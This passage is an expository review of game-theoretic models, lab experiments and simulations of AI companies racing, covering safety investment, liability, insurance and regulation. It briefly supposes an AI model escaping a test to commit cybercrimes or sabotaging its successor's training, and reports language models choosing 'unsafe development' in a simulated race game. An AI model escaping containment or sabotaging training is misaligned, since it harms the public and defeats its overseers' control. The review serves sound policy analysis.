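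Sometimes neither firm wants to release first, even though their combined profits would be higher if one did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It is insufficient for the firms, but may be better for everyone else if the public bears most of the harm. They find that, for a given first-mover advantage, as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms first release prematurely, then release too little for their own good, and finally don't release early, when none should.

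A firm that waits for its rival to take the risk does the opposite of matching. Waiting can work for faulty products, because the first customers find the fault and the company withdraws the system. It would not help against an unrecoverable disaster, which the model excludes by assuming that every release is reversible.

### How much of the racing comes from rivalry

Firms might hurry even without rivals, because they are impatient for profits or ignore the harm their haste does to others. It matters how much of the haste comes from rivalry, because a firm that ignores harm to others needs a different remedy from one that fears losing to a rival.

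In *Strategic Preemption*, two firms compete to deploy first. Deploying costs *I*, and the first firm to deploy gets a prize *V* if its system is safe, which happens with probability *p*. If there is a disaster, each firm loses *D*. When the winner takes everything, the leader expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* and the follower expects −(1 − *p*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so it cancels when a firm compares leading with following, and a firm deploys as soon as *V* reaches *I*/*p*.

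With *p* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20, the deployment point is 1.25. A firm breaks even only at 6.25, and the two firms together break even at 11.25. Between 1.25 and 6.25, which the paper calls the "suicide region", a firm deploys even though it expects to lose. A worse disaster widens this region. Doubling the cost of disaster raises the two break-even points to 11.25 and 21.25 but leaves the deployment point at 1.25.

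Rivalry explains the first part of the gap, from 1.25 to 6.25, and disregard for the other player's loss explains the second, from 6.25 to 11.25. In this winner-takes-all version the two parts are always equal, since each is (1 − *p*)*D*/*p*. Impatience doesn't affect the gap, because the discount rate doesn't appear in any of the thresholds.

The cancellation depends on what a firm expects to happen if it waits. In this model, its rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can hold back, and a greater hazard does make them more careful. *Strategic Preemption* describes the last moment of a race against a rival that is certain to deploy, and offers little information about the years before it.

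Gan separates all three motives. He models laboratories during a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months if three laboratories race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Each laboratory works out how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard to be worthwhile.

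If all three laboratories follow a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for a month's discounting. A laboratory racing the others needs a reduction of 8.3%. It loses 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through poorer odds of winning if it delays a month. It also counts only its own third of the harm that its haste does to all three, so the reduction has to be three times the sum of these losses. Gan divides the total into 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for harm borne by others and 7.5% for the race.

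The 7.5% already includes the effect of ignoring two-thirds of the harm, so this overstates the role of rivalry by making it look like nearly the whole explanation. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each motive separately.

| What drives the laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience, harm borne by others and the contest | 50% | 75% |
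| Impatience and the contest | 3.1% | 33% |
| Impatience and harm borne by others | 0.33% | 12% |
| Impatience alone (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories already count all the harm, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The average is 65%. (Gan's lower figure of 4.1% for the common rule assumes that the laboratories also spend a quarter of their computing power on safety.)

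When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to an average of 44% (69% or 20%, depending on the order). Harm borne by others then explains slightly more than the contest does. The contest's part of the 8.3% also results largely from Gan's decision to set the contest's strength so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research.

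The model shows why requiring more safety work might not slow anyone down. If every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories take computing power from customers and raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%.

In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both the rivalry between laboratories and their disregard for others' losses. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up all of them equally, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Such publication reveals much more than the transparency in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a rival sees how capable a system is without learning how to build it. Gan notes that real publication is delayed, omits some research and also reaches foreign competitors.

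### When one firm is less willing to slow down

Gan assumes identical firms, as do Choi and colleagues and the basic version of *Strategic Preemption*. In their main results, Fudenberg and Koh let the two firms start with different capabilities but give them the same interests. None of these results can directly test whether the least cautious firm sets the level of safety, because they all assume that firms are equally cautious.

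One result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* comes closer to supporting the claim that the least cautious firm sets the level of safety investment. When firms' profits can differ and the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, permanent joint pacing is possible if and only if every firm prefers pacing to racing at every point along the way. A single firm that prefers racing at any point is therefore enough to prevent it.

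Suppose the hazard in the earlier example is a constant 9% a year, and one firm loses only 1% a year when its rival races, instead of 10%. That firm would now give up 9.5% a year in growth if both slowed down, so it prefers to race. The other firm would still give up only 5% a year to avoid the 9% hazard, but permanent joint pacing is no longer possible. The firm with the least to gain from restraint decides for both, even though it fears the same disaster and considers it equally likely.

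In *Racing to Ruin*, the suspicion of a reckless rival can keep two sensible firms racing, even if no such rival exists. When trust is low, they always race to disaster. When it is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and when it is high, they are very unlikely to race forever.

In *Strategic Preemption*, a firm that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, called the saviour premium. The premium equals the cost of a disaster, *D*, multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If the firm puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 78%, with *D* = 20 and *I* = 1, the premium is 0.4, and the firm deploys once the prize reaches 0.75 instead of 1.25. If the firm puts the cost of a disaster twice as high, it deploys at 0.25.

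A firm that worries about safety may therefore deploy sooner for that reason, provided that deploying first would keep the rival's system out. Two firms can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. The paper works out when one such firm would deploy, but not what happens when two of them compete.

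## What can hold safety above the least cautious firm's level

In most of these models, firms respond only to one another. Real developers also have customers who dislike faulty products, face lawsuits when they do harm, and have to obey the law. Any of these pressures could stop a firm from following a reckless rival, or restrain the rival itself.

How strongly the market pushes a firm to prevent accidents depends on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's own customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, that customer can switch to a rival, which loses the firm money even if nobody sues. If a model escapes from a test and commits cybercrimes against strangers, the victims aren't customers, so they can't respond by switching.

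Customers can free ride on safety just as firms do. A disaster that falls on everyone would hurt them too, but each customer has little reason to pay for safety. Suppose one customer's choice of model changes the chance of a disaster by one in a billion, and the disaster would cost that customer the equivalent of $10 million. Choosing the safer model is then worth one cent to that customer.

### Customers who pay for reliability

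Competition can make firms more careful about harms that buyers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

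The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit of sales is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's own task, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data grows. The agency's cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, and *b* measures how much poor safety training adds to it.

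An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking business from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when business moves from one agency to another, but each agency counts it as a gain. Agencies therefore invest more in safety than the industry would choose jointly. With *m* agencies whose services have a similarity of γ, between 0 and 1, each agency overvalues a cut in its costs by a factor of

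(2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ)

If γ = 0.8 and β = 1, two agencies each aim for 29% more safety data than the joint optimum, and five agencies aim for 91% more. (These percentages, and the other worked figures in this discussion of the model, are new calculations from Tsoy's formulas.)

Although this is the reverse of a race to the bottom, more competition doesn't always make services safer. An agency with more rivals sells less, so it saves less by preventing accidents. In the example, each agency's target for safety data falls by 20% when the number of agencies rises from two to five. The joint optimum falls by 46%, which is why the agencies' targets are still above it. With enough agencies, the provider may do all the safety training itself, since its work on one model benefits every agency.

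In Tsoy's solution, an agency's safety investment doesn't depend on what its rivals invest, so a careless agency does not lead the others to invest less. Two assumptions make this possible. First, access to the AI model never gives an agency enough of an advantage to drive its competitors out, so the contest is not very decisive. Second, more safety data never makes the model less useful, so the only tradeoff between safety and performance is the cost of training.

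The frontier developers correspond to the provider, for which the result is less favourable. The provider bargains with each agency separately and keeps only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Suppose it charges a subscription and captures half of the gain (ρ = 0.5). While the agencies still do some training of their own, the provider uses only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference at greater expense. They would be willing to pay the provider more as a group, but they can't arrange this by negotiating separately.

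Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show how rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affects their safety investment. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

Even for smaller errors, customers need to be able to tell which product is safer. Trout reviews economic models in which firms take less care when buyers can't see how safe a product is. Reputation can partly replace this information, but it works less well as the number of competitors grows. Adler (2025), in *Clear-Eyed AI*, gives an example of visible faults leading to quick action. When users were unhappy with a model, its developer's chief executive announced on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some that day. But users who can see a chatbot's answers still can't see whether the model would sabotage the training of its successor.

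A firm pays most of the cost of safety research before it sells anything, so when more firms divide the market, each has fewer sales over which to recover that cost. Rivals can also use the results without paying for them. Trout thinks both problems lead frontier AI companies to do too little safety research.

### Making a firm pay for the harm it causes

Liability gives outsiders some of the power over developers that customers already have. If a court makes a developer compensate everyone it injures, harm to outsiders becomes a cost to the developer, whatever its managers think about safety.

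In Polborn's model, liability raises what a firm loses in a disaster. Two firms with π = 0.1 and α = 3 settle at a 6.7% risk of disaster. If liability doubles each firm's loss, π falls to 0.05 and the risk falls to 3.5%. But if one firm values winning more than the other, liability changes the risk only if it affects that firm, so doubling only the more cautious firm's loss leaves the risk unchanged.

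A court can't take more than a firm has. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it causes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) repeats the economist Steven Shavell's point that such a firm will ignore any liability beyond its assets.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $500 million, because it can't pay more than its assets. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $2.5 billion a year to the public and $250 million to the developer, which will refuse to spend more than that on it. The developer's incentive would be the same if the damage were $5 trillion.

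The problem is worse for smaller companies. *Spreading the Risk* is about AI services that give legal advice, which often come from young firms with little money. Many of these firms also limit their liability in their terms of service. Customers who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer can rarely afford to prove that the AI caused their loss. An outsider hurt in an accident hasn't agreed to those terms, but would still have to prove the cause.

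The risk of going out of business can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability on a firm. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of poor profits or the cost of an accident. If an accident is the greater threat, the firm may take more care than a rich firm would, to protect its future profits. If poor profits are the greater threat, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. Poor profits are probably the greater threat to a developer losing an expensive race, so liability restrains it least when it has the most reason to cut corners.

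### What insurance adds

A law can require developers to insure against the harm they might do. Insurance turns a large, uncertain future loss into a yearly premium, so a firm with few assets can no longer ignore the part of the loss it couldn't pay.

Take a startup with $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. Without insurance, it expects to lose $10 million a year, and halving the risk saves it $5 million. If it must buy $20 billion of insurance at a price equal to the expected damage, it pays $200 million a year, and halving the risk saves it $100 million. The startup would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of it protects other people.

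The saving depends on the insurer noticing that the startup has become safer. If the insurer can't tell, the premium stays at $200 million and the startup saves nothing by taking the precaution. It may then take even less care than before, since the insurer now pays for the damage. Insurance makes an industry safer only if the incentive from lower premiums outweighs this effect. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that firms with few assets do take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

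Insurers have another advantage in a race, because an insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them wins. It can demand the same precautions from all of them and refuse to cover any that won't comply. According to Trout, charging each developer a fair premium would not be enough, because a developer would still gain as much as before from getting ahead.

Competing insurers may undercut one another, however, and accept badly run firms to win their business. The race to the bottom would then have moved from the developers to their insurers. Trout therefore favours a law that leads the major developers to use one specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly, for catastrophic risks alone. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)

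Private insurance is limited too. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, which is 4% of the damage in the $500 billion example. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. In 2025, he judged that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay $20 billion from their own resources, that most AI startups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if their investors stayed calm. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much larger since then, so they would now struggle mainly with losses far above $20 billion.

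No insurer can cover human extinction. Trout hopes that precautions against insurable catastrophes would also make uninsurable ones less likely. This is plausible where both start the same way, for instance with a model escaping from a test, but a premium would not reflect a danger that appears only in much more capable systems.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that a careful company can get its rivals to raise their safety standards. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. It says that "the market agrees" that such systems matter, and that the company wants to keep raising the industry's standard. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei believes Anthropic can start such a race through the way it competes in the market.

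The argument is that firms can match a more cautious competitor rather than the least cautious one. When one developer adopts a safeguard and still sells a leading model, it shows that the safeguard is affordable. Customers begin to expect it, and a rival without it starts to lose business. The rival then copies the safeguard for commercial reasons, even if its managers see little danger.

This can work for safeguards that customers value and that barely reduce performance. It is much less likely to work for a pause in development, because a rival gains by continuing. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive defended the decision by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

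Adler accepts that competition can lead to some improvements, but argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer acts safely. He calls this the adoption problem, and points out that Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He also wants minimum safety practices for every frontier developer.

The effect of incomplete adoption depends on how the firms' risks combine. Suppose eight developers each have a 2% risk, and a safeguard would halve it. If each has an independent 90% chance of adopting the safeguard, all eight adopt it only 43% of the time. If seven adopt it and one refuses, the overall risk under the weakest-link rule stays at 2%. If the risks are independent, the overall risk falls from 14.9% to 8.7%, so the race to the top has achieved most of the reduction that full adoption would bring.

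Safeguards that slow developers down can do harm if only some developers adopt them. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that without regulation, better safety research would make a reckless laboratory more likely to lead the field, because cautious laboratories would adopt the new practices and fall behind while reckless ones ignored them. This is a form of the selection claim, and it depends on the practices putting the laboratories that adopt them at a disadvantage. A safeguard that brings in customers would instead help cautious laboratories take the lead.

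It is also hard to tell whether rivals have copied Anthropic. *Two Anthropics*, a blog essay, notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind share features with Anthropic's, but suggests that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure may have developed these features independently. If so, the similarity is little evidence of what one careful company can achieve by example.

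### How a legal minimum replaces the least cautious firm's choice

A binding legal minimum can hold safety up even if a reckless firm neither wants customers nor fears lawsuits. In the earlier example from Polborn's model, with one reckless firm and α = 30, both firms settled at a 41.7% risk. If a law forbids any level of looseness that carries more than a 5% risk, both firms settle at exactly 5%, and both are better off because neither has to worry that the other will go further.

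Under a legal limit on risk, the legislature sets the level of safety instead of the reckless firm. The cautious firm still gains by matching its rival's risk up to the limit, so the law doesn't make it any safer than required. It would have more reason to stay below the limit if the firms' risks were independent.

Exempting the reckless firm from the law changes who wins. That firm then does best at a risk of about 5.7%, which is enough to win 98% of the time. The overall risk is still far below 41.7%, because the law holds the cautious firm to a promise it couldn't make binding by itself. If a third firm is also exempt, the two exempt firms race each other and the risk returns to about 41.7%.

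A real regulator can't see whether a firm's risk is 5%, so it has to regulate something it can observe, such as tests, security measures or spending. Firms may satisfy the rule without becoming much safer. In Gan's model, the safety-spending rule lost part of its benefit because the laboratories also did more capability research.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

A standard can also fail by applying to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer, which builds an AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist can then add to both before selling the product, and the two share the revenue.

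In the paper's basic example, revenue equals the product's final performance plus its final safety, and each company gets half. Contributing to either safety or performance costs a company the square of the amount it contributes. The table shows the results under different legal minimums, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
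|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the final product only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.4 for the developer's model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model, 1.0 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Without a rule, the final product has a safety level of 0.5. Setting a minimum of 0.4 for the final product lowers its safety to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.4 regardless, so it can stop doing safety work and still receive half the revenue from a product that meets the standard. The specialist does only the minimum, because going further would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue.

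In this example, a minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the final product less safe than having no rule. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing its own safety work. Above 0.5, the rule raises safety, although the specialist still does all the safety work until the minimum is so high that it would rather leave the market.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if both companies would invest in safety as well as performance without regulation, there is always some weak standard that backfires under this type of cost. This is true even if the companies can renegotiate how they share revenue. A rule that binds only the developer never backfires in their model.

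Well-chosen legal minimums for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, as in the bottom row. Each company normally does too little safety work because it pays the full cost and gets half the benefit. Each would do more if it were sure the other would too, and the law provides that assurance.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring. In his model, a minimum that firms already exceed changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces the provider's investment. He attributes the difference to the model by Laufer and colleagues having simpler costs and no competition or detailed bargaining. Bargaining probably matters because Tsoy's provider can charge for the safety work it saves its customers, while the developer in the other model gets only a share of the revenue. The risk that a weak standard will backfire may therefore depend on the contracts between AI developers and the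 businesses that use their models. Tsoy also warns that very strict rules could reduce profits so much that businesses stop using AI or the provider leaves the market.

### Which developers the law leaves out

In late 2026, binding rules on frontier developers mostly concern disclosure and procedure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish the safety protocols for their frontier models, but it sets no minimum level of safety, so a company with weak protocols can comply by publishing them. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and additional duties for the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

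In a statement on American AI leadership, Amodei said that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic supported the exemption to protect startups. A small company is less likely to have a frontier model, but revenue is an imperfect guide to capability. On Trout's figures, Elon Musk's xAI had annualised revenue of only about $100 million at the end of 2024, though by 2025 it controlled a supercomputer with 200,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Such a company could be close to the frontier with its own revenue still well below the threshold. Many companies with so little revenue also have few assets, so liability would do little to restrain them either.

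## Experiments and simulations of technology races

In the models so far, firms work out their best choice and then make it. Polborn also assumes that they settle on the safest of several possible equilibria. Researchers have tested both assumptions on people, starting with a game that works like the weakest-link rule.

### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put students in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student privately chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and then learned the lowest choice in the group. A student's pay for the round, in dollars, was

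0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and every student would have preferred the equilibrium at 7.

Instead, most students ended up choosing the lowest number, 1. In the first round, about a third of the students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. From the fourth round on, at least one student in every group chose 1, and by the tenth round 72% of all students did.

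None of these students was reckless, since they all had the same interests, but doubt about the others was enough to lower their choices. Choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only if there is at least an even chance that everyone else chooses 7 too. In a group of 15, a student who is 95% sure that each of the other 14 will choose 7 puts the chance that all of them do at 49%, so 1 is the better choice.

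When Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, nearly everyone went back to choosing 7, the highest effort level, but effort collapsed again once the cost was restored. If AI firms behaved like these large groups, they would end up at a more dangerous equilibrium than the one Polborn focuses on.

### What restores high effort

Small groups do much better. Most pairs who stayed together for several rounds reached 7, but students who got a new partner each round did not. A student in a pair needs to be only 50% sure that the other person will choose 7, and a student in a group of three needs to be 71% sure of each of the others. This is encouraging for AI, where only a few companies build the most capable systems.

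Large groups can sustain high effort if they start small. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, began with pairs and slowly added people until each group had twelve. Some of these groups kept effort high when the newcomers had seen the earlier rounds, while groups that started with twelve people fell to low effort.

Communication also helps groups reach high effort, even when nobody has to keep their word. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-Play Communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) found that groups of nine who announced their intended choices before each round reached high effort far more often than groups that couldn't send messages.

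In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let people choose whom to play with. People who chose high effort refused to play with those who chose low effort, and the excluded players soon raised their effort to get back in. Groups of all sizes then reached the best outcome.

AI developers can't easily copy this last remedy. They can refuse to work with a careless rival, but they would still suffer if that rival caused a disaster. Also, as in Hirshleifer's models, nobody in this game wins a prize by undercutting the others, so a player's promise to choose 7 is easier to believe than an AI developer's promise to slow down.

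### A race between two companies

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a prize. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played as a company racing against another participant's company.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

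The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings from the race, while the loser faced no risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner that had played unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

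The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in units, if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum of 10%, a player limited to these two plans does better with unsafe development whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival's plan. Two players who trust each other can earn 59 each by staying safe, but a player who expects an unsafe rival does better by developing unsafely too.

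People chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers found no difference between 60% and 90%, though before collecting the data they had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task weren't more likely to choose unsafe development.

The drop from 64% to 56% is hard to interpret. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once they accounted for nationality and other differences, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

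### Whether players reacted to the rival or to their own position

Players reacted more clearly to the rival's last move. Suppose a player who is level with a rival would choose unsafe development half the time after both had played safe. The researchers' fullest analysis implies that the player would choose it about 65% of the time if the rival had played unsafe instead.

Position in the race mattered too, but less consistently. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. In the same example, being one step behind after two safe choices would raise the player's rate of unsafe choices from 50% to 57%, and being one step ahead would lower it to 43%. A player would have to be about two steps behind for position to matter as much as one unsafe choice by the rival. Falling that far behind takes four rounds in which only the rival plays unsafe.

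The effect of position also depended on the player's own last choice. Adding up the published estimates shows that, after a player had chosen unsafe development, being further ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. This may be because people who often play unsafe move faster and so tend to be ahead. If so, the estimates could understate the pressure that people feel when they fall behind.

The evidence for matching also has weaknesses. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed. The analysis they had planned in advance gives each pair its own general tendency to play unsafe. In that analysis, a rival's unsafe choice raises the odds of an unsafe reply by about a third instead of about 80%, and neither this effect nor the effect of position is quite statistically significant.

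Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the same data by training a program to predict people's next choices and measuring how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last choice accounted for 48% of that reliance and the gap between the players for 14%. But the program's predictions were only slightly better than guessing, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

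This experiment gives moderate support to the idea that competitors lower their safety to match a rival's. But people didn't necessarily do so out of fear. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing an always-unsafe rival could play safe once and copy the rival from then on. That player would finish half a step behind, face no risk of a setback, and earn 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for playing unsafe from the start.

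The winners had also played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than the losers. This fits the selection claim, but it follows largely from the rules, which let unsafe companies move faster.

### How much small stakes can tell us about firms

Bonuses from the race and the separate gambling task came to at most £5 per person. A setback cost a participant a few pounds and hurt nobody else. The leaders of an AI company have far more to gain and lose, and a disaster could kill people outside the company or destroy the company. They also have years to decide, with advice from lawyers, engineers and investors. The 56% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often real firms would cut corners.

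Small experiments are better at testing whether a mechanism works at all. In experiments with the minimum-effort game, people who all want the same outcome can still fail to reach it, and changing the size of the group can be enough to fix this. This result does not depend on the players being students, although experienced managers might coordinate better or worse.

The race experiment can't isolate the effect of competition, because every player had a rival. A version with a single company would show how often people choose unsafe development simply because it pays more. Players behaved differently, but the researchers didn't give one player a stronger desire to win or less to lose than the other, so the experiment can't show how a cautious firm would respond to a rival with more reason to take risks.

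### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game, with each model racing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

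The table shows unsafe choices at each maximum risk for people and for the five models with published figures. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
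| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models played unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their play. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last choice best predicted what Claude Sonnet 5 would choose, as it did for people, but the gap between the players was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano.

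The researchers then ran races with three to five copies of GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83% and 87% of the time. With no added instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed with its position in the race. The payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of companies, so these races can't isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

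A model's choices also depended heavily on wording. Telling a model to act as a bold executive instead of a very cautious one raised its unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. When tested on its understanding of the game, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how firms behave. They also can't show whether a reckless model makes a careful one less safe, because each model played only against itself.

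### When unsafe firms spread

Simulations can follow a whole population of firms over time. In the model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, pairs of firms race repeatedly, and firms tend to copy those that earn more. There are three strategies:

- Always safe firms take every precaution, which costs money and time.
- Always unsafe firms take none and move *s* times as fast, but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their earnings.
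- Conditionally safe firms start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

When the finish is near, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two competing firms each win half the time, whether both are safe or both are unsafe. Two unsafe firms finish *s* times as fast, but the winner loses the prize if it suffers a setback, which has probability *p*. Safe development is therefore better for everyone if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

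That isn't enough for safe development to spread. An unsafe firm wins the whole prize against a safe rival. Averaged over safe and unsafe rivals, unsafe firms win three times as often as safe ones, so safe development spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, these two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe firms take over even though everyone would earn more if all firms were safe. Conditionally safe firms can't prevent this by matching an unsafe rival, because they have already fallen behind by the time they react.

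Matching works much better when the prize is so distant that ordinary income matters more. In Han and colleagues' example, if nobody detects unsafe firms, safe firms spread only when the risk of a setback is above about 64%, but conditionally safe firms spread once it is above about 25% (new calculations from their payoffs). The second threshold is lower because an unsafe firm gains little from a rival that will copy it from the next round on. But 25% is too favorable to matching, because the model leaves out the setback risk that the copying firm takes on when it becomes unsafe. If that firm faced the same risk, the threshold would be about 50%.

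Unsafe development spreads more easily when there are more competitors. As with the unilateralist's curse, a larger field is more likely to contain at least one unsafe firm, which then wins. This fits the selection claim, because no firm has to lower its standards during a race and other firms copy the winner later.

People in the race experiment behaved much less predictably than simulated firms. According to Pham and colleagues, the standard simulation of that game predicts 99% unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The simulation came close to the participants' actual choices only after its designers made copying almost random. At that setting, a player copies someone who earned 50 units more only 62% of the time. The thresholds are therefore better read as showing which way competition pushes firms than as forecasts.

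Inspection can push firms towards safety. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators that slow down any unsafe firm they catch. Firms see how much a regulator has invested in detection before deciding how to behave, so a good regulator can deter unsafe behaviour without catching anyone. Paying regulators only for each unsafe firm they catch removes this deterrent, because a regulator that deters every firm earns nothing. The researchers recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found.

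### When some firms have more influence

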